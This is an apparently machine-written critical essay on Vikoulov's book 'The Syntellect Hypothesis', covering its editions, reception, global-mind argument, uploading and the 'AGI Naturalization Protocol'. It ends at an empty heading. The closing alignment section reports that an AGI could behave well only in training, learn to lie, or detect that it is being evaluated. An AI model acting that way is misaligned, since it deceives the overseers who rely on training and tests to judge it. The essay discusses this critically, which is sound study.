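# Alex Vikoulov's book "The Syntellect Hypothesis" (2019)

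## The book, its author and its reception

*The Syntellect Hypothesis: Five Paradigms of the Mind's Evolution* is a self-published 2019 book in which the Russian-American futurist Alex M. Vikoulov argues that people and machines are about to fuse into one self-aware global mind, the Syntellect. He describes this fusion as the third of five stages in an evolution of mind that began with the first cells and continued through human culture and technology. In the last two stages, minds that need no particular body spread through the universe, and the universe itself becomes a conscious mind.

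The book fits many other subjects into this framework. The publisher's blurb, reproduced on AbeBooks, covers topics from the Big Bang to anti-ageing medicine, psychedelics and "Star-Trekonomics", and lists ten hypotheses and models besides the one in the title. Vikoulov calls the book "my personal quest to reconcile science, theology and philosophy of mind". It therefore mixes forecasts that events could refute with metaphysical claims that no observation could settle, and a reader has to distinguish the two.

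### The author and the editions

Vikoulov is an economist by training. The fullest account of his career is *Alex M. Vikoulov*, a profile on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation. Born in Russia, he studied humanities at Tomsk State University, joined the bank Incombank as a statistical analyst in 1990, and ran Sibmarket Financial, an early Russian hedge fund, until he emigrated to the United States in 1994 at 24. He graduated from Armstrong University in 1999 with degrees in finance and economics, and later worked at Prudential Securities and the payment processor First Data. The profile mentions a long-standing passion for physics and philosophy but no degree in either, nor in neuroscience or computer science. Readers who cannot check the book's physics themselves therefore cannot rely on his professional training, although his arguments could still be good.

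Vikoulov's own press, Ecstadelic Media Group, published the book. The public relations, digital media and publishing company is in the San Francisco Bay Area and describes him as its founder, chief executive and editor-in-chief. Its name comes from his term "ecstadelics". Vikoulov (2019), *33 Crucial Terms Every Futurist, Transhumanist and Philosopher Should Know Going Forward*, a glossary of the book's terms, defines these as technologies for producing ecstatic states, such as artificial realities that imitate the effects of LSD.

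The archive of the company's website begins in January 2016, and the glossary links to essays there for nearly every term. The essays overlap with the book; *Is God the Ultimate Computer?*, for example, is an abridged passage from it presented as a separate article. The first edition followed in early 2019. Barnes & Noble gives the date as 8 February, the length as 380 large-format pages and the publisher as Barnes & Noble Press, its self-publishing service, while the Lifeboat profile gives the date as January. Ecstadelic published an expanded "deluxe" edition of 525 pages on 1 January 2020, and an audiobook of sixteen and a half hours followed that August. The glossary dates from May 2019, so its definitions correspond to the shorter edition.

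Vikoulov has reissued and extended the material ever since. Between April and November 2019 he published four shorter e-books on related themes, including the origins of humanity and the physics of time. Between 2020 and 2022 he turned the book's five parts into separate e-books under the series title *The Cybernetic Theory of Mind*.

| Part | Title in Vikoulov's synopsis | Separate e-book | Released | Pages |
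|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Biological (Genetic) Evolution | *Noogenesis* | 30 March 2020 | 184 |
| II | Techno-Cultural (Epigenetic) Development | *Technoculture* | 9 September 2020 | 200 |
| III | The Cybernetic Singularity: The Syntellect Emergence | *The Cybernetic Singularity* | 10 January 2021 | 255 |
| IV | Transdimensional (Infomorphic) Propagation and Universal Expansion | *Theogenesis* | 1 October 2021 | 211 |
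| V | Conscious (Awakened) Universal Mind and Multiversal Propagation | *The Omega Singularity* | 15 January 2022 | 149 |

The five come to 999 pages, but Kindle and printed pages differ in length, so the total doesn't reliably show how much text he added. A documentary based on the book, hosted by Vikoulov, premiered in June 2021. Ecstadelic published his book on AI alignment, *Superalignment*, in February 2026.

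### The ideas behind it

Vikoulov writes as a transhumanist, someone who believes that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. In the glossary, he describes the aim of transhumanism as "continuity of subjectivity", meaning that a person's experience should continue in some other medium after the body fails.

Many transhumanists forecast a technological singularity. In the usual version, machines become able to improve their own design, each generation builds a cleverer one, and change soon goes beyond anything people can foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the forecast's best-known advocate. A hostile blog post, Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, sums up his version as the claim that progress in AI, nanotechnology, biotechnology, computer science and neuroscience is carrying people towards a radical transformation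 of their minds and bodies. Vikoulov accepts the forecast but thinks the decisive event is a merger of people and machines, in which people are not left behind because they are part of the mind that wakes up.

The book's cosmic scale comes from two older traditions. One is Russian cosmism, an early twentieth-century movement that the writer Antonin Tuynman introduces in the foreword. According to his text, which appears as Lifeboat Foundation's *Masterpiece*, the cosmists wanted to settle the planets and stars, extend life radically, and use technology to make people immortal and even resurrect the dead. Tuynman singles out the rocketry pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who also thought atoms were in some sense alive. This view is close to panpsychism, which holds that mind is present in all matter.

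The other is the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who held that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness. In his account, the Earth first acquired a layer of living things, the biosphere, and then a layer of thought, the noosphere, which human minds form together as they communicate and accumulate knowledge. He expected this process to end in the Omega Point, a final state of greatest complexity and consciousness. In Tuynman's reading, the Omega Point is also in a sense already present, so that God is both within the world and beyond it. Teilhard treated the noosphere as a biological idea as well as a religious image. His essay on its formation, first published in 1947, is subtitled "A Plausible Biological Interpretation of Human History", and the philosopher Vidal (2021) has compared it line by line with present-day science.

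Vikoulov adopts both the direction and the end point. In the glossary he writes that a "strange unseen teleological attractor" draws evolution forward, where "teleological" means explained by a goal. Mainstream biology includes no such attractor. Variation and selection work on what already exists, and they can make organisms more complex or, as with many parasites, simpler. If evolution has no destination, the five stages are at most a description of what has happened on Earth so far followed by a guess, and the later stages do not follow from the earlier ones.

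Vidal and Vikoulov also differ on how the noosphere relates to the singularity. Vidal contrasts discussion of the noosphere with discussion of the singularity, and remarks that the latter concentrates on the promises of intelligent machines but offers little on the planet's pressing problems. Vikoulov merges the two, and in the glossary he uses "Syntellect", "Noosphere" and "Digital Gaia" as names for the same thing.

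### The five parts

The clearest outline of the book is Vikoulov (2018), *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, a synopsis he put online on 15 May 2018, about nine months before the first edition. He raises more questions in it than he answers, but he answers several of them in the glossary and some published excerpts.

Part I covers biological evolution, including how the first brains arose, what kinds of mind are possible, and what it might be like to be a bat or an octopus. The main answer in Vikoulov's synopsis is that organisms are a kind of computer. In his view, they have processed information and passed it on since the first cell, and passing it on is the purpose of life. He calls this view "computational biology", which is also the name of an established discipline that uses computers to study living things and does not require the view that they are computers. Organisms clearly do pass on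 information, through their DNA. But natural selection explains why good copiers become common without assuming that anything aims to copy, and the synopsis contains no argument that passing on information is life's purpose.

In Part II, culture takes over from genes as the carrier of information. Vikoulov describes a loop that has shaped the human mind throughout history, in which people design tools, from the first fire to the smartphone, and the tools reshape their users' minds. Ideas travel between minds as memes, Richard Dawkins's word for units of culture that spread by imitation. Vikoulov calls all this "epigenetic", a word biologists reserve for changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence unchanged. He also asks whether only living things can be conscious and whether consciousness is linked to quantum mechanics. The first question matters a great deal for the rest of the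 book, because a mind made partly of machines could hardly awaken as a whole if only living tissue were capable of experience.

Vikoulov connects this history with the forecast through a rule he calls "exponential evolution." In the glossary, this amounts to the claim that any evolutionary process always speeds up. Human technology over the past few centuries fits the claim well enough, but the fossil record includes long stretches in which species barely change, so the claim does not hold universally.

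Vikoulov considers Part III, on the Cybernetic Singularity, probably the most important part for the theory. In it he asks whether people are turning into a new hybrid species joined in a global mind, how anyone could build a friendly AI and survive the explosion of machine intelligence, and what fusing with the Syntellect would feel like from the inside. He answers yes to the first question and uses the Syntellect Hypothesis to explain how. According to the hypothesis, a complex system becomes a single self-aware superorganism when the interaction of its parts passes a threshold. On AI, he urges people to give up what he calls "carbon chauvinism", the habit of treating minds that are not made of living matter as a rival camp. The part also has three chapters on the physics of time, including Chapter 11, which presents his own theory, Digital Presentism. Vikoulov believes that nobody can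 understand consciousness without understanding time, which helps explain why these chapters appear in the middle of a forecast about machines.

Part IV describes what comes after the merger. Its inhabitants are infomorphs, minds that exist as information and can instantly share knowledge and experience over a network. Vikoulov extends the trend towards complexity and integration until one superintelligence takes in the entire universe and creates simulated universes of its own. He calls this "Theogenesis", the birth of a god. In an excerpt from the e-book of this part, he writes that people are already laying the foundations, and that some present-day feats of information engineering may end up inside the architecture of "God". This is a very long extrapolation from the history of one planet. A mind of that size would also face much longer communication delays than a planetary one, since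 light takes around 100,000 years to cross our galaxy alone.

Part V is about the ultimate destiny of the universe. Vikoulov says that the universe will wake up as a single mind, and that this is not unusual, because reality as a whole, the "Omniverse", is a fractal in which infinitely many civilisations have gone or will go the same way. In a passage in *Is God the Ultimate Computer?*, he argues that whatever can happen will happen given enough time, so a conscious universe is inevitable "because it is possible". But a possible event may never occur, even in endless time, if its chance shrinks fast enough from one age to the next, and Vikoulov gives no reason to think that the chance of a conscious universe doesn't shrink that fast.

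### Reception

Almost all the published comment on the book is praise, much of it from people with some tie to the author. Four endorsements in Ecstadelic's catalogue are the most notable. Ediho Lokanga, a theoretical physicist at Euclid University, calls the book "the work of a genius". Jim Elvidge, who writes on digital philosophy, finds its extrapolations of the future "irrefutable". Zoltan Istvan, the founder of the U.S. Transhumanist Party, especially likes the idea that the singularity is essentially a merging into one global mind. The futurist John M. Smart recommends the book and welcomes its "timely discussion of the Transcension Hypothesis".

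That hypothesis is Smart's own. It holds that advanced civilisations turn inward, to ever smaller and denser forms of computing, and so vanish from view instead of colonising the galaxy. Vikoulov builds on it in the Chrysalis Conjecture, his explanation of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Smart may well be right that the discussion is good, but he is not neutral, because he is praising the book for taking up his own idea. The other three endorsements are enthusiastic, but none examines an argument or raises a difficulty. Among the lesser-known endorsers on the cover, Alex Yamane says he is a friend of Vikoulov's, and Melroy Dsouza signs as an "ardent follower".

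Tuynman, who called the book a "masterpiece and bestseller" when he posted his foreword online, is also published by Ecstadelic, which released two of his books in 2019, both with forewords by Vikoulov. The one review of any standing is by Oberon Zell, a neo-Pagan writer who has argued since the early 1970s that the Earth is a single living organism. In his review, which appeared on the publisher's website in February 2022, Zell called the book "brilliant and complex", compared it to an entire graduate course, and was pleased to find quotations from his own writings of fifty years before. Two months later, Vikoulov posted his foreword to Zell's *GaeaGenesis* on the same site. The book's warmest readers thus share Vikoulov's outlook, and several have published books with forewords by him, though this does not make their admiration insincere.

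There is little evidence of how ordinary readers received the book. "Best-Seller of 2020-2023" is the publisher's label, and the catalogue gives neither a sales figure nor the list on which the book appeared. The Barnes & Noble page seems to show only one rating, of five stars, which is too few to support a conclusion. Transhumanist readers did notice the book. Live Forever Club's *Alex Vikoulov summarises his Syntellect Hypothesis* (2020), published on a site about life extension, condensed an essay that Vikoulov had adapted from the book and focused mostly on mind uploading.

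No independent critical review of the book or academic work testing the Syntellect Hypothesis has come to light. The closest criticism concerns the singularity in general. The *Scientific American* post calls its followers a cult, and Vidal cites authors who regard it as a technological utopia. These objections are aimed at Kurzweil and apply to Vikoulov only where he relies on the same forecasts. So far, no one has published a criticism of his metaphysics or of the threshold at which a network is supposed to become a mind.

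Vikoulov is satisfied with how the book has aged. In a January 2026 anniversary post, also titled *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, he describes the Syntellect as "a working hypothesis under active experimental validation". He points to the progress of AI since 2019 and the growth of collective intelligence but cites no experiment.

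## The Syntellect: the word, the hypothesis and the argument for a global mind

In the glossary, Vikoulov defines the Syntellect as "the unified mind of civilization", which takes in every natural and artificial mind through information networks. He defines the Syntellect Hypothesis there as the claim that this mind goes through a "phase transition" to self-awareness when the "intellectual synergy" of its components reaches "threshold complexity". A phase transition is an abrupt change of state, like water freezing, and synergy is what parts can achieve only together.

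A reader can accept the word "syntellect" without accepting the claim that a global mind would be aware of itself, because networks might one day connect all minds so tightly that they work as one, and the whole might still lack that awareness.

### Where the word comes from

Mikhail Epstein, a Moscow-born literary theorist at Emory University in Atlanta who invents words as a literary genre, defined "syntellect" in *A Lexicon of Neologisms* before Vikoulov used it, and in almost the same words. Both men derive it from the Greek *syn* and "intellect", and both definitions begin "the unified mind of civilization that integrates all individual". Epstein continues with "minds, both natural and artificial", and Vikoulov with "natural and artificial minds". Epstein's definition ends with the "cumulative effects of informational networks", and Vikoulov's with the "mediation and accumulative effects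 of information networks".

Epstein's web page is undated, but other evidence points to 2003. Epstein (2011), in *PreDictionary*, lists "syntellect" among the words he first posted online that year. The lexicon's companion page on internet terms refers to 2003 as the current year. The word does not appear in an earlier sample, Epstein's *Lexicopoeia* (copyright 2000 to 2002), though that sample is short. Vikoulov was using the word by July 2016, when he invited a reader of his website to join a Facebook group called "Singularity: The Syntellect Emergence". He probably used it by December 2015, when he first published an essay that mentions the Syntellect Hypothesis. Epstein therefore used the word about twelve years before Vikoulov.

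Vikoulov does not credit Epstein in the glossary, where he presents all 33 terms as "newly-introduced", or name him in the published excerpts on the global mind, which mention many other people. He may credit Epstein elsewhere in the book. Vikoulov may also have found the definition without Epstein's name attached, because Epstein posted his coinages on Urban Dictionary and other sites that accept free submissions. Epstein does not claim to be the only inventor of his words and notes that several people often coin the same one. Independent invention could explain the shared word, but it is unlikely to explain why both definitions begin with the same nine words.

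Epstein had much of the idea as well. In his entry, an "intellectual network" connects all thinking beings and gradually develops into "a new form of consciousness". He named this network InteLnet, after the online humanities community that, according to Filosofia's *InteLnet*, he founded in July 1995. He also imagined the syntellect as the ruling principle of a future world government. Vikoulov likewise expects the global mind to govern civilisation. He adds the threshold to Epstein's definition, expecting an abrupt change rather than a gradual one.

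Several of the other "newly-introduced" terms are also older than the book. Charles Platt used "infomorph" in his 1991 novel *The Silicon Man* for a mind held in computer memory. "Coopetition", a blend of competition and cooperation, is a business term that Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff used as the title of a well-known 1996 book. Teilhard wrote of "noogenesis", the origin and growth of mind, and Vikoulov's entry links to an encyclopaedia article on the word. Vikoulov does credit the Mental Universe Hypothesis to a 2005 essay in *Nature* by the physicist Richard Conn Henry. "AGI Naturalization Protocol" and "cogno-ecstasis", his word for the intense pleasure of learning something, appear to be new. The publisher's blurb on AbeBooks mentions only "a dozen" neologisms, which is probably more accurate than 33.

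### The argument from cells

The case for the hypothesis rests on an analogy. Life on Earth once advanced from single cells to many-celled organisms, and Vikoulov (2016), in *The Syntellect Emergence*, an excerpt from the book, says that humanity is now turning into "one planetary superorganism" in the same way. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Single cells joined into organisms that are individuals in their own right.
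2. People and machines are now joining through networks in the same way.
3. A system becomes aware of itself once its parts are integrated closely enough.
4. Therefore people and machines will become one self-aware mind.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people and machines will keep joining until they are integrated closely enough.

The premise about cells is true, but it is not enough to support Vikoulov's conclusion. Cells joined into larger organisms many times in separate lineages, and most of those lineages, including plants, fungi and seaweeds, have no nervous system. Joining alone evidently does not produce a mind. Cooperation among an animal's cells also has a genetic basis that cooperation among people lacks. Nearly all of the cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so a skin cell whose death benefits the body still helps copies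 of its genes survive.

In another excerpt, Vikoulov argues that all life descends from one cell and is therefore still "a single total organism". But common descent does not make many organisms one, just as having the same parents does not make two sisters one person. He also suggests that a complex system with a network of internal feedback loops may count as living "in the abstract sense", which would include a pond or a national economy. By the end of the argument, however, he treats the superorganism as literally alive and conscious, and he gives no reason for moving from the abstract sense to the literal one.

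The second premise, about people and machines, is partly true. Far more people exchange far more information than a generation ago. It is less clear that they are joining as cells did, because the links between people are still very narrow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second. By contrast, about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Vikoulov expects an exocortex, computing outside the skull that works as part of the mind, to close this gap, so the premise depends on a technology he is also forecasting.

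*The Coming New Global Mind* (Vikoulov, 2016) describes even wars as the Global Mind "having an internal dialogue". If both peaceful cooperation and fighting show that people are merging into one mind, no pattern of human behaviour could count against the claim.

### Other versions of the global brain

Vikoulov draws on earlier writers about the global brain, who disagree about whether such a brain would be conscious. He cites Howard Bloom's *Global Brain* (2000) for the idea that connected people and machines resemble neurons. Most of Bloom's examples are much older than computers. Bloom begins with colonies of bacteria that swap chemical signals and genes, and argues that life has pooled information in this way for billions of years. The global brain he describes already exists and does not need to become conscious.

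The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen is closer to Vikoulov in his interest in computer networks. Vikoulov opens one excerpt with a quotation in which Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to spread across all people and artefacts instead of being confined to one AI system. But in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen (2012) calls the global brain a metaphor for a network of people, computers and knowledge that makes decisions and solves problems with nobody in control. This claim is about what the network can do and does not require it to have experiences.

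In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) sets out her own version as a formal argument. She reasons that AI systems will become "hyperintelligent", that one or more of them will operate globally across the internet, and that people will become nodes in them, giving and receiving signals. A handheld device is enough to make someone a node. She concludes that such people become part of a global brain, but her conclusion, unlike Vikoulov's, does not include a shared self-awareness. She describes today's internet as a "hodgepodge of fairly unintegrated programs", though she expects that to change within five to ten years if current trends continue.

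Schneider allows for "one or more" global brains, and her example is a future network of Google's services. The possibility of more than one is a difficulty for Vikoulov, because the companies and governments that build the networks have reasons to keep them apart. Several rival systems could each become highly integrated without forming a single mind of civilisation.

Topher McDougal, an economist who works on development and peacebuilding, comes closest to Vikoulov's conclusion. *Could a planet really develop a brain?* (McDougal, 2025), an excerpt from his book *Gaia Wakes*, describes an AI-powered planetary brain that could "quite literally" give the Earth a single consciousness. He too reasons from earlier steps in the history of life: simple cells, complex cells, animals with brains, and centralised states. He proposes that successful units first prey on others, then come to depend on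 them as prey runs short, and that the resulting collectives survive only if they develop a centre that processes information for the whole.

This gives McDougal a reason to expect a brain to appear, whereas Vikoulov relies mostly on a resemblance. It does not show that the brain would be conscious. McDougal's fourth step is evidence against that, because states have had centres of information for thousands of years and hardly anyone thinks a state has feelings. McDougal is also more cautious than Vikoulov. He says he cannot call the outcome statistically probable, and he expects people to end up "subordinate" to the new intelligence.

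### From cooperation to consciousness

The argument depends on its third premise, that enough integration produces self-awareness. This premise is easy to accept too quickly because phrases like "global mind" cover three different things: coordination, in which parts adjust to one another, as drivers do in traffic; collective intelligence, in which a group solves problems well; and shared consciousness, in which the group itself has experiences in addition to those of its members.

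The essayist Charles Eisenstein makes a similar distinction in *Qualitative Dimensions of Collective Intelligence*. He notes that most research on the subject concerns the ability to perform tasks, which researchers can measure, while another meaning of "intelligent" implies some kind of consciousness. Anita Williams Woolley and colleagues (2010) studied task performance in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave small groups a range of tasks and found that groups good at one tended to be good at others, and that the average intelligence of the members only weakly predicted this general ability. So groups can have abilities of their own, but nothing in the results suggested that the groups were conscious.

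Vikoulov could reply that people are prejudiced against minds that are spread out in space. The best argument for that reply is in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialism here is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent aliens with unusual bodies, including some whose heads contain millions of cooperating insects instead of neurons. If these aliens talked and acted as people do, most materialists would accept that they were conscious. But the United States also has many parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, responds to threats and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel challenges materialists to name a feature that the aliens have and the country lacks, and he finds the usual candidates unconvincing.

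The argument makes a conscious civilisation harder to dismiss, but it helps Vikoulov less than it first appears. If the United States is conscious, it became so without AI, brain implants or a singularity, and nobody noticed. Group minds would then be ordinary, and the "awakening" that Vikoulov predicts might have happened long ago. He also cannot simply adopt Schwitzgebel's starting point, materialism, because he rejects it and holds that consciousness is fundamental. Many readers will also find it more likely that something is wrong with the materialist theories than that a country has experiences, and Schwitzgebel leaves that response open.

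### Where is the threshold?

Even someone who accepts group minds needs to know when one would appear. Physicists can state the temperature and pressure at which water freezes, but Vikoulov gives no unit or value for "threshold complexity" and no way to measure it.

One way to set the threshold is to count parts, using the human brain and its roughly 86 billion neurons as the standard. The world has about 8 billion people, so by this standard humanity has less than a tenth of the parts it needs. But Vikoulov also includes "trillions of sensors" in his global brain. Even one trillion is almost twelve times 86 billion, so with sensors counted the planet would be well past the threshold.

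Another way to compare the planet with a brain is to count connections. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. If every person keeps in touch with 150 others, the world has 8 billion × 150 ÷ 2, or 600 billion, human links, which is at most 0.6 per cent of the brain's total. The hypothesis does not specify what to count, and that choice determines whether the planet has too few parts, more than enough parts, or far too few connections.

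The brain shows why such totals are a poor guide. Around 69 billion of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps to control movement, yet people born without a cerebellum are still conscious. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Someone in deep, dreamless sleep has the same neurons as when awake, and practically the same connections, but little or no experience. Consciousness must therefore depend on how the parts are working together at the time. Vikoulov's phrase "intellectual synergy" suggests something similar, but he would have to say which kind of synergy he means and how much is enough.

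### Would people remain individuals?

In *The Coming New Global Mind*, Vikoulov promises readers that although humanity will become one mind, the Syntellect, "you'll always perceive yourself as an individual!" He describes a person whose consciousness would "snowball" into the global one, and who could remember many people's birthday parties and suppress unwanted memories at will.

Vikoulov's reason is that individuality is an integral part of subjective experience. This may be true of experience as people know it now, but it is less clear that a person who remembers a billion childhoods, and cannot tell which was originally theirs, is still the individual he made the promise to.

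Integrated information theory gives a more specific reason for doubt. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory, and Vikoulov borrows its vocabulary when he describes conscious experience as "integrated information". It assigns a physical system a quantity called phi, which measures how far the causal workings of the whole go beyond those of its separate parts. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when systems that could be conscious overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious.

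Tononi and Christof Koch apply the rule to conversation in *Consciousness: Here, There and Everywhere?* (2015). Two people who talk influence each other, but each brain is far more integrated than the pair, so there are two minds and no third. If engineers joined the brains more and more closely, the phi of the pair would at some point exceed that of either brain, and a single new mind would replace the two old ones. On this theory, a global mind such as the Syntellect could be conscious only if the people in it stopped being conscious individuals.

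Vikoulov can reject the theory, which is highly controversial. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called it pseudoscience. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to deny that one conscious being could contain others. There is also a real case of partly shared experience. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels, yet they have separate personalities and speak for themselves. Their case suggests that people could share some experiences and remain distinct, but it provides no evidence of a further mind that contains both girls.

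Part of the difficulty is that Vikoulov's forecast has two versions. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Cybernetic Singularity*, which presents the same prediction, first describes a "global community of hyperconnected digital minds" and then, within two sentences, a network that "wakes up" as a conscious superorganism. A community of minds would keep the promise of individuality without being a new mind. If the network does become a new mind, Vikoulov has to argue that its members survive as subjects of their own.

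### The claim of experimental support

In January 2026, Vikoulov claimed that experiments had validated the Syntellect and that collective intelligence had gone "from metaphor to measurable force". Researchers have begun to measure the collective behaviour of AI agents. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had pairs of language-model agents repeatedly choose a name from a list and rewarded them when their choices matched. Each agent knew only its own recent encounters, but whole populations settled on a common name. Some populations also developed a bias towards particular names that the agents did not show individually.

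Christoph Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied something closer to Vikoulov's "intellectual synergy". He used information theory to test whether the state of a group of language-model agents predicted its future better than its members did separately. The agents played a guessing game without talking to one another and with only minimal feedback on the group's result. When Riedl gave them distinct personas and told them to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles and worked towards the shared goal.

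These experiments support the modest claim that groups can have properties their members lack. Neither experiment tested for self-awareness. Riedl's results also count against treating synergy as a sign of a unified mind, because the groups given neither personas nor such an instruction showed strong synergy over time even though their members hardly coordinated with one another.

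## Merging with machines, making AI benevolent, and the predicted dates

Speech and screens carry too little information to join eight billion people into one mind, so Vikoulov has to explain how people would become part of the Syntellect. In excerpts from the book and related essays, he describes people gradually leaving their brains behind. They first add computing outside the skull, then replace their neurons with artificial parts over several decades, then upload their minds, and finally live as infomorphs. He sees this as a route to immortality and a protection against dangerous AI.

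### Does the person survive the move?

The first addition is the exocortex. Vikoulov imagines people "upthinking" their minds onto cloud computers using ingestible nanobots, until the whole Web works as an extra layer of brain. Live Forever Club's summary describes it as a further hemisphere that communicates with the two biological ones. A person would almost certainly survive this stage, because the original brain is still working. Someone who lost the connection might lose skills and memories, as a stroke patient does, but would still be alive. The more practical worry is that people would depend on whoever runs the servers.

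The next step is what Vikoulov calls a "decades-long process of incremental neuronal replacements". If a surgeon replaced a single neuron with a device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, nobody would say that the patient had died, and no later replacement seems to be the fatal one either. This isn't enough to conclude that the patient survives the whole process, because taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet eventually there is no heap. The argument also needs the premise that the device does everything that matters about a neuron, including whatever the neuron contributes to experience.

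The philosopher David Chalmers defended that premise in the 1990s. If a patient's experience faded as the devices were implanted but their behaviour stayed the same, they would sincerely report seeing bright red while experiencing a dull pink. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. His argument is a good reason to take gradual replacement seriously, but it isn't a proof.

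The upload itself is harder to defend. Vikoulov says that a "one-session" upload may be necessary only as a safeguard, to remove discrepancies between the physical and the digital mind. But if artificial parts have replaced the neurons one by one, there is only one mind. Discrepancies could exist only if someone had built a second mind beside the first, and the original person would then still have to die. The usual objection, made on The NESS, the website of the New England Skeptical Society, is that the machine may be self-aware and may believe that it is you, but it is a copy.

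The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth thinks such objections could lead to people's deaths. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), he calls brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death", and begins with a patient whose best hope is untested surgery on a deep aneurysm. How well the comparison with surgery works depends on what the patient wants to save. A copy may be enough for someone who wants their memories, attachments and projects to continue, but it is little comfort to someone who wants to go on having experiences.

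Vikoulov replies that "continuity of subjectivity" carries the person across. But a copy made overnight would also remember yesterday and feel continuous with it, so that feeling cannot show whether the person was carried across or copied. In the glossary, Vikoulov promises a "back-up copy of your consciousness on the Cloud". A backup would lack everything the person experienced since the last save, and technicians could start two of them at once.

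Vikoulov's deeper reply is that there is only "one Universal Consciousness" and that each person's core self is already universal. On this view, the original and the copy share a self, and nobody is lost. But that self would also survive an ordinary death without an upload, because it would live on in other people. The only reason to upload would be to preserve what is particular to one person, and a universal consciousness doesn't settle whether uploading moves that part or only copies it.

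The same problem arises for the infomorph. Vikoulov describes a "multividual" who uses a biological or cybernetic body in the physical world and one or several avatars in virtual ones. If the body and avatars have separate experiences at the same time, continuity can no longer be used to identify a single survivor.

### Raising a benevolent machine

Vikoulov expects AGI to arrive before most people have made this move, so he needs a way to make it friendly. In a 2016 essay on EcstadelicNET, his company's website, he sees only two possible outcomes, "immortality or oblivion". He proposes three methods: simulated human lives, ethical rules written into the machine's code, and links that join AGIs and people in one network. He describes the first, the AGI Naturalization Protocol, in the most detail.

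The designers give the AGI a mind modeled on the human brain and raise it from infancy in a virtual world, with a loving and stimulating family. There it learns human morality and manners, and acquires a scientific vocation and spiritual beliefs. The designers build this world from digital records that begin in the 1950s, and its calendar catches up with the real date as the training ends. The AGI then enters the physical world, and the designers may or may not tell it that its past was a simulation.

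Vikoulov expects the graduates to consider themselves human and to see unenhanced people as a "Senescent Parent Generation" rather than as inferiors. He wants AI to learn from living a life rather than from a rulebook because people mostly act from habit and come up with reasons afterwards, so practice should form a better character than instructions would.

The general idea goes back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that programmers might build a child's mind and educate it. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang apply it to safety in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015). They argue that a learning system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so nobody can prove in advance that it will be safe. But they expect the first AGI to start out ignorant and short of resources, so its makers can teach it, watch for radical self-improvement, and let it develop only as far as they are comfortable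 with.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also doubt that AGI can be guaranteed to be friendly, and look for ways to improve the odds. Their nine proposals include both ethical teaching suited to the system's stage of development and tying AGI closely to the global brain. Two of Vikoulov's three methods therefore had close precedents, though he adds the idea that the AI being taught believes it is human.

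Vikoulov also speeds up the schooling, which weakens the case for it. Bieger and colleagues rely on teachers who can see trouble coming and step in. Vikoulov thinks a simulated life might take a few hours or even minutes, because digital minds may run millions of times faster than brains. At a million times normal speed, thirty years pass in about sixteen minutes. Supervisors could pause the run or search its record with software, but the method's safety would then depend heavily on those checks.

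Even a slow upbringing may fail, because good behavior doesn't prove that an AGI is friendly. In *The challenges of bringing up AIs* (2012), the researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that a well-behaved AGI might be friendly, but it might also have learned to lie, might change once it leaves training, or might have formed the wrong idea of what counts as human or as suffering. A machine with the goal of deceiving people would have good reason to learn what they value. Ben Goertzel replied that he was confident because of OpenCog, the AI design he was working on, whose explicit goals programmers could inspect, at least while the system was simple. Vikoulov cannot use that reply without specifying a design. Copying the brain approximately may not help either. Another participant noted that small differences in human brains produce sociopaths, whom ordinary child-rearing does not reliably make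 moral.

The AGI might also work out that its world is a simulation. Vikoulov thinks the imitation need not be perfect, because the AGI has nothing to compare it with. But Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that models can often distinguish tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. The AGI could also read Vikoulov's own essay, which is among the records from which designers would build the virtual world. In it, he suggests that its readers may be AGIs going through the protocol.

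Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, would use that suspicion rather than avoid it. He proposes teaching AI systems that reality is a simulation, by analogy with psychopaths who restrain themselves because they believe they are always watched and sure to face consequences. An AGI that behaved well only for this reason would not have adopted human values, and it could lose its motive to behave well if its makers told it that the simulation was over.

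Someone must also choose the life the AGI lives, including its country, class and faith. Vikoulov suggests a "Meta-Religion" whose followers aim to build the "Universal Mind", so the AGIs would finish their training believing in his cosmology. Goertzel and Pitt take disagreement more seriously. They hold that a blend of values will be broadly acceptable only if the different parties agree that it includes enough of what they consider essential.

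An AI taught in an accurate simulation would learn human vices too. In a 2016 post about homelessness on EcstadelicNET, Vikoulov himself warns that conscious machines will observe how people treat the poor and "internalize" it. If the AIs in the simulation are conscious, as he intends, each failed trial is also the life of a conscious being.

### Safety through merger

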